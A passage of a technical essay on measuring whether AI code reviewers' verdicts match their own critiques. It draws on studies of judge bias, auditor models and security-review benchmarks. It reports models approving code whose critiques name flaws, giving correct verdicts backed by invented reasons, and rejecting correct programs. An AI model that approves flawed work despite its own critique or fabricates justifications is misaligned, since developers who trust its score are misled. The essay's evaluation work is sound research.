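The research plans were built to have a correct answer, but ordinary design choices often don't have one, so a model's preferences also need to be compared with developers' preferences. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 automated judges on choices that developers had made between two outputs from coding assistants. It used about 500 choices from each of three settings: code editor completions, requested edits, and chat.

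The best judges agreed with developers 68% of the time on completions, 67% in chat and 56% on edits. These figures are 6 to 18 points above chance, and they exclude pairs where the judge's choice changed when the order of the pair was reversed. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on completions, at 68.1%, but its overall accuracy was 55.6%, apparently because that measure counts changed choices as errors.

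Developers don't always agree with one another. On 30 examples per setting, the majority choice of other annotators matched the original developer's in 83% of completions, 70% of chats and 67% of edits. These samples are small, but they suggest that even an excellent judge would agree with the original developer well under 100% of the time, especially on edits.

Mittal and colleagues had a model mark which output in each pair did better on criteria such as clarity and error handling, then estimated how strongly each criterion predicted the choices of developers and of each judge. For completions, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code fitted its functional purpose and too little to whether it was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they gave more weight to explanations than developers did and less to details specific to the problem.

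In one example, two completions calculated how long a share price had gone without exceeding its current value. One set the first day's answer explicitly and started the loop on the second day, while the other was shorter and handled every day in the loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges with a consistent preference chose the shorter one.

A judge that undervalues clarity could accurately describe code as unclear and still prefer it. Mittal and colleagues didn't check whether the critiques flagged unclear code, so their results show that the judges' priorities differ from developers', not that the judges' verdicts conflict with their critiques. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may come closer to developers' choices.

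### One answer or separate conversations

The tester also has to decide whether the model writes its critique and verdict together, because a named flaw alongside a score of 9 means something different when the two come from separate conversations. Ebadian et al. and Mittal et al. both asked for an explanation and a choice in one answer. The tester could instead ask for a critique of the order service in one conversation and a score in another.

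| How the tester asks | What the 9 may mean |
|---|---|
| Critique and score in one answer | The model described the flaw but gave it little weight |
| Critique and score in separate conversations | The model gave the flaw little weight, or didn't notice it while scoring |
| Score in a new conversation that includes the critique | The model gave the flaw little weight, or doubted what the critique said |

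Asking for the critique and the score in one answer suits the main test best, because a developer normally receives them together and the tester knows that both come from the same reading of the code. However, each can influence the other. A model that expects to give a score may write its critique to justify that score. Their order can also matter, so it has to be the same for both variants.

Separate conversations help the tester measure how writing a critique affects the score. Suppose the degraded order service averages 9 when the model gives only a score and 7 when it also writes a critique, while the clean variant averages 9 both ways. Writing the critique then seems to make the model take the flaw into account. If the degraded variant also averages 9 both ways, describing the flaw has made no difference to the score.

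Passing a critique to a new conversation can improve a verdict. When Ebadian and colleagues gave models three independent reviews of each research plan, both-orders accuracy on the harder pairs rose, more for Opus 4.7 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But those reviews sorted their concerns into critical, notable and minor, so the improvement may have come from showing the model how much each concern should count rather than from separating the critique from the verdict.

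A follow-up in the same exchange can also correct errors, but which ones depends on its wording. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) describes a procedure in which a model scores code with a short explanation, then reconsiders both. The model can revise the score only if it decides the explanation was wrong. This would help if the model had marked the order service down for an imaginary bug, but not if it had correctly described the hard-wired gateway and still given the design a 9, because the explanation is already right. To catch that case, the follow-up has to ask whether the score fits the flaw.

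## Measuring whether critique and verdict agree

For each review of a degraded variant, the tester now knows whether the critique names the planted flaw, under the flaw-naming rubric, and whether the verdict is favourable. The percentage of reviews that name the flaw and the percentage with an unfavourable verdict can't show whether critique and verdict agree, because two models can have the same percentages and behave in opposite ways.

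### Equal totals, opposite behaviour

In an invented example, models A and B review the same 100 degraded variants, each from a different shop. A score of 6 or less counts as an unfavourable verdict. Each model names the planted flaw in 70 reviews and gives 60 unfavourable verdicts.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw named, verdict unfavourable | 60 | 35 |
| Flaw named, verdict favourable | 10 | 35 |
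| Flaw missed, verdict unfavourable | 0 | 25 |
| Flaw missed, verdict favourable | 30 | 5 |

To find how often a model gives a favourable verdict despite naming the flaw, the tester divides the second row by the sum of the first two. This gives 10 / 70, or 14%, for Model A and 35 / 70, or 50%, for Model B. A developer who reads only Model B's scores would miss half the warnings in its critiques.

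Model B also gives an unfavourable verdict more often when it misses the flaw (25 of those 30 reviews, or 83%) than when it names the flaw (50%). Its low scores seem to come mostly from other criticisms.

The totals alone only loosely limit the result. If 70 of 100 reviews name the flaw and 60 have an unfavourable verdict, between 30 and 60 reviews do both. Between 14% and 57% of the reviews that name the flaw could therefore have a favourable verdict. Model A is at one end of that range and Model B is near the other.

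Cohen's kappa gives a single figure for the whole table. Critique and verdict agree when the model names the flaw and gives an unfavourable verdict, or misses it and gives a favourable one. That happens in 90% of Model A's reviews and 40% of Model B's. Chance agreement is the same for both, 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The results are:

- Model A: (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.78
- Model B: (0.40 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = −0.30

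Model B's critiques and verdicts agree less often than they would if the verdicts were shuffled at random among the critiques. Model A's kappa of 0.78 is the highest possible with 70 critiques that name a flaw and 60 unfavourable verdicts, because the critique and verdict must disagree in at least 10 reviews.

Kappa is a poor main measure, though. It counts praise for a variant whose flaw the model missed as agreement, so a model that named 10 of 100 flaws, marked down those 10 variants and praised the other 90 would score a perfect 1. It also weights a favourable verdict after a named flaw the same as an unfavourable verdict after a missed one, although only the first suggests flattery. The tester should publish all four counts and use the share of named flaws with a favourable verdict as the main result.

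Measured agreement also depends on whether the calculation starts from the verdicts or from the critiques. *RTLReviewBench* audited 1,309 correct verdicts that a hardware module was buggy and found that 94% of the explanations cited the real defect. In one of the exceptions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with a faulty reset but blamed legal syntax and never mentioned the reset. In the invented example, the figures equivalent to that 94% are 60 / 60 for Model A and 35 / 60 for Model B. The audit is a good check on whether rejections have the right reason, but it counts only rejections, so it can't show how often a model described a bug and passed the module anyway.

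If Model B named mostly trivial flaws and Model A mostly serious ones, some of the gap between 50% and 14% would be due to the flaws rather than the models. The tester can reduce this problem by calculating the rate separately for each severity level and by comparing the models on the variants where both named the flaw.

### Agreement with the critique or with the flaw

So far, agreement has meant that the verdict reflects the planted flaw. It could also mean that the verdict follows from everything in the critique. A verdict can meet one definition but not the other, as these reviews of the degraded order service show. We assume here that developers have agreed the gateway flaw warrants a score of 7 or less.

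| Critique | Score | Follows from the critique? | Reflects the planted flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing handles a declined card, and the method names are confusing." | 4 | Yes | No |
| "The class creates its own gateway, which is a trivial blemish on excellent code." | 9 | Yes | No |
| "The class creates its own gateway, so it needs a redesign before the shop can grow." | 9 | No | No |
| "The class creates its own gateway. Fix this before adding features." | 6 | Yes | Yes |

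Both 9s fall in the same cell of the joint table, although they have different causes. In one case, the model underrates the flaw in both its critique and its score. In the other, it describes the flaw as serious but doesn't lower the score for it. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs to know what score the critique implies.

### Inferring the score with the real one hidden

In a hidden-score check, a reader tries to infer a critique's score from its text. The tester removes the score and any phrase that reveals it, such as "ready to merge", then gives the reader the critique and the definition of each point on the scale. The reader doesn't see the code or the model's name, and isn't told which variant the critique describes. They write down a score or answer "can't tell".

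Suppose the model gives both the degraded order service and the clean variant a 9, while readers infer a 6 from its critique of the degraded service and an 8 from its critique of the clean one. The verdict on the degraded service is 3 points higher than the critique implies. Because the clean variant also shows a 1-point gap, 1 of those 3 points may only mean that the readers are stricter than the model. The remaining 2 points suggest that the verdict doesn't reflect something in the critique of the degraded design.

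The reader can be a person or another model, but a model that sees the code may ignore the critique and score the design itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models asked to predict the outputs of text classifiers seemed to do something similar, classifying the texts themselves. On several datasets, a model told only the task and the category names matched the classifier more than 70% of the time, and adding explanations of how the classifier worked usually helped little.

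Hiding the category names created another problem. Poché and colleagues replaced them with labels such as "Class_1" and added a useless explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for, and it outscored every genuine method. Similarly, a critique that ends with "superb work" may let a reader guess a score of 9 without weighing any of the complaints.

Two baselines help detect whether a reader can guess the model's score without using the specific findings. In one, the reader gets the scale but no critique. If the model gives nearly everything an 8 or a 9, a reader who always guesses 9 will look accurate. In the other, the reader gets only the general praise or blame. The check is useful only if readers guess more accurately with the full critique than in either baseline.

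A high success rate can also come from a model's phrasing. *READER* (2026), a study of systems that detect AI-written text, trained a simple classifier to recover a detector's verdict from its written rationale. The classifier was almost always right, even after the researchers masked explicit label words. That shows a close link between rationale and verdict, but a classifier trained on one system's rationales can learn that system's stock phrases. For the order service, readers who haven't studied the model's habits are a better guide to what a developer would take from the critique.

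A tester shouldn't expect a perfect match either. In *Fault of Our Stars* (2026), a study of visitor reviews written by people, the rating and the text disagreed in 18.6% of cases, partly because a rating gives an overall judgement while the text gives details. Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, used over 30,000 submissions to a machine learning conference to predict which papers were accepted. Predictions from reviewers' scores were 91% accurate, and those from their text were at most 81% accurate. Even the reviews of rejected papers had more positive than negative words. The 10-point gap suggests that politeness makes a critique sound kinder than its author's score, though it isn't a rate of contradiction, because each decision drew on several reviews. If politeness leads readers to infer scores that are too high, the hidden-score check will understate how flattering the verdicts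 are.

Wen also shows why a model reader needs checking: GPT-5 added errors of its own even when it was given only the numerical scores and no prose to interpret. It predicted the decisions with 86% accuracy, while a fixed cut-off on the average score reached 90.65%.

### An auditor that sees the verdict

A method that needs fewer resources is to give another model both the critique and the verdict and have it check whether they agree. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method on judgements of answers to medical and scientific questions. Two judge models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, checked each answer against one criterion at a time. An auditor model, GPT-OSS-120B, then received the answer, criterion, critique and verdict, and assessed whether the critique supported the verdict. The consistency score is the share of judgements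 that passed this check.

The study had eight settings, which combined two judges, two answering models and two subjects. In seven of them, true-or-false verdicts were more consistent with their critiques than ratings from 0 to 10 were. This may be because a rating has more ways to be wrong. A critique that identifies one missing requirement supports "false", but it may not show whether the rating should be 3 or 6. The auditor's instructions allowed for small differences in ratings, so this probably explains only part of the result.

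Putting the verdict before the critique also raised consistency in seven of the eight settings. But it made the judges more lenient, and they accepted more of the answers that deserved acceptance and more of those that didn't. A model that gives a favourable verdict and then writes reasons for it will look consistent, so a consistency score alone is not enough to choose a prompt by.

The number of questions in a request can also affect consistency. When Zhang and colleagues asked for verdicts on all the criteria at once, consistency fell sharply for the small Qwen judge, while for GPT-OSS-20B it rose in some cases and fell in others. A tester who asks for separate scores for design, naming and error handling in one answer should check that each score matches its own part of the critique.

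An auditor that sees the verdict may look for a way to justify it, and one that sees the answer may bring in its own opinion. Zhang and colleagues told their auditor not to fail a rating just because it would have graded the answer differently. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* similarly instructs GPT-4o, its auditor for functional-correctness verdicts, to ignore whether the code is right and compare only the verdict with the rationale. The auditor also records the direction of each contradiction. A test for flattery needs this because approving code despite a damning rationale is a different problem from rejecting it despite a favorable one.

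Auditing models can also favour explanations from their own model family. Both auditors in *RTLReviewBench* did so, by up to 9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers therefore used auditors from two providers, a tie-breaker and human review. GPT-OSS-120B belongs to the same family as one of the judges it audited, so comparisons between the two judges deserve some caution.

### When the automatic reader found a gap that people didn't

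The closest published example of a hidden-score check is *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected human preferences between pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages and asked twelve models to judge the same pairs with written rationales. The study doesn't involve code, but it tests whether someone can recover a preference from the rationale alone.

The automatic reader was a small model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. It rated how strongly each rationale implied three sentences: that response A was better, that B was better, and that they were equally good. The sentence with the highest rating became the inferred verdict.

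Mikhailov and colleagues then gave people the same task. For English, Norwegian and Urdu, two annotators per language read rationales without seeing the instruction or the responses, and chose A, B, a tie or "can't tell". The sample had 390 rationales from models and 75 from people as a control. Annotators identified the right preference from 99% of the control rationales. They agreed on 92% of the 135 model rationales that two people read (kappa 0.88), so the task was clear enough.

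| Reader | Verdict recovered when the model was right | Verdict recovered when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 79.1% | 70.1% |
| People | 84.7% | 86.6% |

Here a model was right if it agreed with the original human preference. People found its reasons no less consistent with its verdict when it was wrong. They could still tell what it had chosen in 87% of those cases, and only 2% of the rationales pointed to the correct answer, so the models had mostly defended their wrong choices coherently. The automatic results did show less consistency for wrong verdicts, and a tester relying on them might treat inconsistency as a warning sign.

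The automatic reader agreed with people on only 72% of the model rationales. Agreement ranged from 54% for rationales by Qwen3-32B to 95% for those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 24 to 39 rationales per model. A ranking of models by consistency could therefore partly reflect how easily the reader interprets each model's rationales. A current language model might be more accurate than this small one, but a tester would have to check its readings against people's, separately for each reviewing model. The automatic reader's confidence can help somewhat in choosing which rationales people should check, since it agreed with people 83.6% of the time when its top rating was at least 0.5 and 60.5% otherwise.

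Removing phrases that reveal the verdict can also remove the reasons for it. When Mikhailov and colleagues deleted every sentence that contained a word such as "better" or "equally", the automatic reader's success rate fell from 70.7% to 64.3%. In one rationale, the first sentence preferred B because it was more accurate, and the rest described A's errors. Without that first sentence, the automatic reader found almost no support for any of the three options and picked A by default. For the order service, the tester should delete only the words that state a verdict, so that "Excellent class, but it creates its own gateway" becomes "It creates its own gateway". Since this can also make a critique sound harsher, the tester should run the check on both the original and edited versions.

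### How much the flaw should lower the score

A score of 9 can be fair if the gateway flaw is minor. Under the consistency rubric in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026), a high rating is likewise compatible with minor weaknesses. The tester therefore needs a figure for how many points the flaw should take off the score.

Before seeing any model's verdict, the tester estimates how much the flaw should lower the score by having several experienced developers score both variants independently. They use the same scale and the same description of the shop's plans that the model will get. Suppose five developers give score drops of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The median, 2, is the best single estimate of the warranted drop. The lowest, 1, is the most lenient and makes a fair standard for judging flattery. A model with an average drop of 1.5 is lenient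 but within the range of expert opinion, while one with a drop of zero is more lenient than all five developers.

This standard can also replace the fixed cut-off of 6 in the joint table. A verdict on the degraded variant then counts as unfavourable if it is at least 1 point below the model's average score for the clean variant.

The developers can also rate the flaw's severity in words, but the scale shouldn't have too many levels. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) defines nine severity levels for factual errors, but human ratings in a pilot study reliably distinguished only six. For a design flaw, four levels may be enough: cosmetic, minor, worth fixing soon, and worth blocking the change.

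After the model has given its score, the tester asks it to rate the severity of each flaw it named, using the same four levels. Asking earlier could change the score. If the model gave the design a 9 but rates the gateway flaw as serious enough to block the change, its score contradicts its severity rating. If it gave a 9 and rates the flaw as cosmetic, but the developers consider the flaw more serious, the score is consistent with the model's severity rating, but that rating is too mild.

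The model's severity ratings can't replace developers' ratings. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people and models scored the quality of items with controlled errors on a 100-point scale. People scored an item with a wrong colour about 20 points lower than one with a wrong age. Of the models, GPT-4o scored the wrong-colour item about 2 points higher than the wrong-age one, a difference small enough to be chance, and Doubao scored it about 10 points lower. The results show that a model can recognise two errors and rank them differently from people, though the errors weren't in code.

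Comparing the score with the clean variant's also corrects for a model's general generosity. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models and found that some gave even rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8. If a model adds the same 2 points to every score, subtracting one variant's score from the other removes them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that harshness mattered when people used the scores as absolute values, but couldn't show that it changed which judges ranked best. The subtraction fails near the top of the scale, where a clean variant that would otherwise get an 11 is capped at 10.

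Approval rates for degraded code also need to be compared with those for clean code. In a small developer study in *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025), participants accepted 83.3% of the smell-free code without changes. They rejected or wanted to change about one in six clean samples, so a model that rejects 20% of degraded variants may hardly be reacting to the planted flaws.

### Repeated runs

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that when each judge rated the same response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from that judge's most common score. If one score in five differs from the most common score and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of two scores differs is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Two 9s for the order services could easily become an 8 and a 9 if the judge rated them again.

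Besides averaging the repeated scores, the tester should report how much they vary. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) does this with three runs, using the standard deviation and the share of responses that got exactly the same score every time. Consistent scores can still be wrong. A model that gives both order services a 9 in every run has a standard deviation of zero, but its score drop is also zero.

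The way agreement is measured affects whether ratings or true-or-false verdicts look more repeatable. Zhang and colleagues ran each judgement five times and averaged the agreement over the ten possible pairs of runs. They gave partial credit for ratings, so a difference of 1 point on their scale from 0 to 10 counted as 0.9 agreement. If one run out of five gives an 8 and the rest give a 9, four of the ten pairs differ by a point and the average agreement is 0.96. If one true-or-false verdict out of five flips, four pairs disagree completely and the average is 0.6. Ratings scored higher in seven of eight settings, but the partial credit may account for much of the difference.

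Repetition creates a trap for the joint table. Suppose three runs on the degraded order service give these results:

| Run | Names the flaw? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 5 |
| 2 | Yes | 5 |
| 3 | No | 9 |

The average score is 6.33, which is favourable under the fixed cut-off of 6, and most of the critiques name the flaw. A tester who summarised the runs before filling in the table would record a named flaw with a favourable verdict, although no run produced that combination. The tester therefore classifies each run by its own critique and verdict before averaging the results for each variant.

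### Confidence intervals and paired tests

The invented rates of 14% and 50% each come from 70 named flaws. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 24% for Model A and 39% to 61% for Model B. If Model B had named only 10 flaws and given a favourable verdict on 5, its rate would still be 50%, but the interval would run from 24% to 76%. The tester therefore needs many more variants to estimate this rate precisely for a model that rarely names the flaw.

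These intervals assume that each variant is reviewed once and that the variants are unrelated. If there are repeated runs, or several variants from one project, the tester can use a bootstrap instead. A program draws variants at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the set contains. It keeps all the runs of each variant together, recalculates the rate and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If variants share a project, the program should draw whole projects instead of single variants. Mikhailov and colleagues resampled whole instructions because up to ten of their comparisons shared each instruction.

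For scores, the tester uses one drop per pair of variants, which removes differences between shops that affect both variants equally. Suppose 20 pairs have a mean drop of 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is 1.2 / √20, or 0.27, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. The interval includes zero, so the model may not be lowering its scores for the flaw at all. It also lies below 1, the standard that the developers set, so the verdicts are flattering on average. With the same mean and spread but only 5 pairs, the interval would run from about −1.2 to 1.8 and include both zero and 1, so the tester couldn't distinguish a flattering model from a fair one. To show flattery, the tester needs an interval that lies entirely below the standard, not just a drop that doesn't differ significantly from zero.

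A comparison between two models should also be paired. Suppose Models A and B both named the flaw in the same 50 variants. Their verdicts matched in 24 of these, only Model B's was favourable in 22, and only Model A's was favourable in 4. McNemar's test excludes the 24 matches and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 if each model were equally likely to be the lenient one. The exact p-value is about 0.0005, so chance is a poor explanation. Because both models named the same flaws in the same code, an easier set of flaws can't explain Model B's more favourable verdicts.

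## Disagreements found in code review experiments

Two published experiments come close to filling in the joint table for code review, but one covers functional bugs, the other covers security, and neither covers design. A tester can prove a bug with a failing test, or a security flaw with a working attack, without asking developers whether the flaw counts.

### Correct and buggy programs for over 700 tasks

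In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen tested whether models judge code correctly and whether their reasons support their verdicts. They collected over 700 short Python tasks from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task has a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one, so the pairs resemble clean and degraded variants. The model saw one program at a time and had to say whether it met the requirement, without running any tests.

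Each model worked under three prompts. The shortest required only a yes or no, the next also required a brief explanation, and the longest required a yes or no, followed by a justification and a repaired program only if the answer was no. The verdict came first in all three. The table gives the percentage of correct HumanEval programs that each model rejected.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With justification and repair |
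|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |

Every model rejected more correct programs under the longest prompt than under the shortest. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, its false rejections rose from 184 to 451, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none.

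GPT-4o's verdicts on MBPP programs were harsher but less informative under the longest prompt than under the shortest. Under the shortest prompt, it approved 64% of the correct programs and 4% of the buggy ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. Under the longest, it approved 12% of the correct programs and almost none of the buggy ones, a gap of about 12 points. By the same measure, a design reviewer that marks everything down would look strict, but its verdicts would barely change when a flaw was planted.

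Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given in 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Complaints about style or readability were rare. However, the prompts asked only whether the code met its requirement, so this is weak evidence of how models weigh design.

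These models are old now. Rejecting correct code is common among newer ones too, but the rate varies widely. *RTLReviewBench* tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and buggy hardware modules. Together they rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct modules and GPT-5.4 rejected 29%, but Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only 2%.

### Approvals with negative reasons, rejections with positive ones

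For the two prompts that asked for reasons, GPT-4o labelled each pair of verdict and rationale as consistent, contradictory or unclear. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 147 contradictions, 88% of which were approvals with a negative rationale. Such approvals are the closest match in these results to a review that names the gateway flaw and gives the order service a 9. GPT-4o's own reviews contained 61 contradictions, and in 93% of them it rejected the program while its rationale described the code as correct.

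Both percentages are shares of the contradictions, not of all reviews, so the 88% figure does not mean that Gemini approved 88% of the programs it criticised. The published error rates and the number of tasks allow a rough estimate of how common each kind of contradiction was.

| Approximate figures, both prompts combined | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 350 | 1,100 |
| Approvals with a negative rationale | 4 (1%) | 129 (12%) |
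| Rejections | 2,500 | 1,850 |
| Rejections with a positive rationale | 57 (2%) | 18 (1%) |

Rejections made up 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, which is unremarkable because the model rejected about 88% of everything it reviewed. If its contradictions had been spread evenly across its reviews, about 88% of them would have been rejections. Gemini's figure is stronger evidence of a tendency, because approvals made up 88% of its contradictions even though it approved only 37% of the programs. The 12% figure may be too low, because the longest prompt didn't ask a model to explain an approval, and some approvals probably came with no reasons that could contradict them.

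An approval with a negative rationale isn't always a flattering verdict, however. About 960 of Gemini's 1,100 approvals were for correct programs. If the model approved a correct program and then described a bug that didn't exist, only the critique was wrong. The contradictions are counted by model, without separating correct programs from buggy ones, so the number of flattering verdicts among the 129 is unknown.

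The labels also need caution, because GPT-4o supplied them all, including those for its own reviews. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt any single labeller. In that study, three models listed the errors in 3,000 structured explanations of possible memory flaws in C and C++ code. One model reported 152 cases where the verdict was inconsistent with the analysis behind it, another reported 422 and the third 2,205. The models received no list of error types, which probably widened the spread. When Hu and colleagues reversed verdicts and had models check for a mismatch, the models caught nearly all of them. Models seem to detect blatant contradictions reliably but disagree about the subtler ones that occur naturally.

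*RTLReviewBench* reports that in 15 of about 2,700 responses, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. In one, the module was required to output 1 when its two inputs matched. Gemma 4 marked the module correct, then explained that the module did the reverse and concluded, "The implementation is buggy." A program that read only the verdict would have accepted the module.

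### Naming the symptom and naming the cause

A reviewer can also reject faulty code without explaining what is wrong with it. To measure this, Jin and Chen took the buggy programs that each model had rightly rejected and compared its rationales with two labels for each known bug. One label gives the symptom, such as incorrect output, a crash or a program that never finishes. The other gives the cause, from six types that include missing logic, surplus logic and a wrong value. GPT-4o again graded the rationales.

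On HumanEval, GPT-4o's rationales matched the symptom in 98.2% of cases and the cause in 59.1%. All five models showed a similar gap on all three benchmarks. The widest gap was Llama 3.1's on QuixBugs, where it matched every symptom but only 41.7% of the causes. The partial critique of the order service also names only a symptom, that `placeOrder` is hard to unit-test, and not its cause.

The size of the gap depends partly on the labels. Most explanations for rejecting a program mention that it will give wrong answers, so the symptom is easy to match. The cause is harder to match because the same bug can fit more than one type. In one example, a function should count the digits of a number, but its loop stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model's rationale included both the faulty condition and the correction, which is to continue the loop until 0. But it also described the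 digit-counting logic as missing, whereas the label for this bug is a wrong value, so the grader recorded a mismatch.

A critique like that would count as a hit under the flaw-naming rubric for the order service, since a developer would know which line to change and how. The 59.1% figure may therefore understate how often GPT-4o gave a usable diagnosis. It is better evidence that models and labellers classify bugs differently. Rationales matched the label for 81% of the bugs labelled as missing logic, but 55% of the rationales for bugs labelled as surplus logic named a different type.

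### Separate scores for verdict, flaw and evidence

Security reviewers often have to decide whether to let a change into the shared code, and a reviewer can block a harmful change for a reason unrelated to the harm. To measure this, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, introduced MalPR-Bench, a benchmark with 89 harmful pull requests and 50 harmless ones. For each harmful change, they fixed in advance which vulnerability a review should identify, what evidence it should give, and which neighbouring problems earn no credit. A review of a harmful change then gets four scores, each 0 or 1:

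- V, for verdict, is 1 if the review blocks the change.
- I, for identification, is 1 if the review correctly describes the target flaw, including the behaviour it affects, the protection that is missing or broken, and the consequence.
- E, for evidence, is 1 if I is 1 and the review also points to the code that proves the flaw is real.
- A, for attributable block, is 1 only if V, I and E are all 1.

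Two models gave initial scores for I and E without being shown which system had written the review. Two people together settled every disagreement between the models and checked a sample of the agreements.

A review that describes the right mechanism but denies that it affects security earns I but not E, so earning I doesn't show that the reviewer took the flaw seriously. The critique of the order service that called the hard-wired gateway "a trivial blemish on excellent code" would fall into this group.

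### Blocks that rest on the wrong flaw

Chen and colleagues compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with PRGuard, a system they built. They counted a change as blocked if CodeRabbit raised an actionable security finding and rated it critical or major. Of 31 harmful changes, CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the target flaw in only 16.

One change let users resume a paused task by sending its identifier. The software didn't check that the task belonged to the user's project, so a user could open another project's saved conversation. CodeRabbit blocked the change because of how a web page displayed a secret. A developer who fixed only the display would still have shipped the code without the ownership check.

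The published scores are detailed enough to fill in the joint table for CodeRabbit, and for PRGuard on a separate set of 37 harmful changes that Chen and colleagues call Pool B. They ran PRGuard with two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

| Outcome for a harmful change | CodeRabbit, 31 changes | PRGuard with DeepSeek, Pool B | PRGuard with GPT-5.5, Pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target flaw identified, change blocked | 16 | 33 | 26 |
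| Target flaw identified, change not blocked | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Target flaw missed, change blocked | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Target flaw missed, change not blocked | 7 | 0 | 0 |

CodeRabbit blocked the change every time it identified a target flaw. Where its verdict and diagnosis disagreed, it had always blocked a change for the wrong reason. But it identified only 16 target flaws, so the true rate at which it identifies a flaw and still lets the change through could be as high as about 17% at 95% confidence.

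The eight misplaced blocks are a third of CodeRabbit's total, but that fraction depends on which changes were in the test. Twelve of the 31 changes came from vulnerabilities that PRGuard, running on GPT-5.5, had discovered in real projects. On those 12, CodeRabbit blocked 10 and identified 4. On the other 19, it blocked 14 and identified 12, so only 2 of the 14 blocks were misplaced. PRGuard with DeepSeek blocked 22 of the 31 and identified 22. Its lead over CodeRabbit in identification came entirely from the 12 discoveries, since both systems identified 12 flaws on the other 19. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from these cases which reviewer is better in general.

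Misplaced blocks were most common when the flaw was a missing check, as it was in 14 of the 31 changes. CodeRabbit blocked 9 of those 14 and identified the missing check in 3. In the other 17 changes, where the unsafe code was visible, it blocked 15 and identified the flaw in 13. It identified none of the 7 flaws whose evidence was outside the changed files.

Access to the whole repository did not stop OpenAI's Codex agent from blocking changes without identifying their flaws. Chen and colleagues ran the agent twice on each of three changes where the evidence of the flaw was in a similar but unconnected part of the code. It blocked the change in four of the six runs and never identified the flaw. It did better when the evidence was in a file that the change touched, identifying three of four flaws.

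Other studies find correct verdicts with wrong reasons at very different rates. In *RTLReviewBench*, Llama 3.3 flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that 30.3% of models' correct verdicts on vulnerabilities came from invented or causally wrong reasoning. Hu and colleagues report that about 60% of correct verdicts included fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their standard is stricter because an unverifiable claim may still be correct.

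Hu and colleagues also had four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, judge 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Every vulnerable function used memory after the program had released it. The models gave the right verdict 46% to 60% of the time but named the right type of flaw in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so many of the correct verdicts may have been luck, and the models may have made up reasons to fit them.

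### Flaws that PRGuard named but did not block

The PRGuard columns show the opposite disagreement. With DeepSeek, PRGuard identified all 37 flaws in Pool B but blocked only 33 of the changes. The pool resembles a set of degraded variants, because Chen and colleagues made each harmful change by removing the protection that a real security fix had added. At first sight, the other four changes look like flattering verdicts, because PRGuard named the flaw but did not block the change.

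But PRGuard's model doesn't choose the verdict in the way a chatbot chooses a score. The model describes what the change does, then proposes possible vulnerabilities. In a separate request, it checks each proposal against the code and marks it as validated, downgraded or rejected. A fixed rule then sets the verdict:

- If at least one vulnerability is validated, PRGuard blocks the change.
- If none is validated but at least one is downgraded, it comments without blocking.
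- Otherwise, it approves.

The model writes the review only after the verdict is set, and it can't change the verdict. PRGuard downgrades a vulnerability when necessary evidence is missing, such as confirmation that an attacker can reach the unsafe code. The developer may still read an accurate description of the flaw, but PRGuard doesn't block the code change until the evidence is complete. This evidence requirement can produce a mild verdict even if the model considers the flaw serious.

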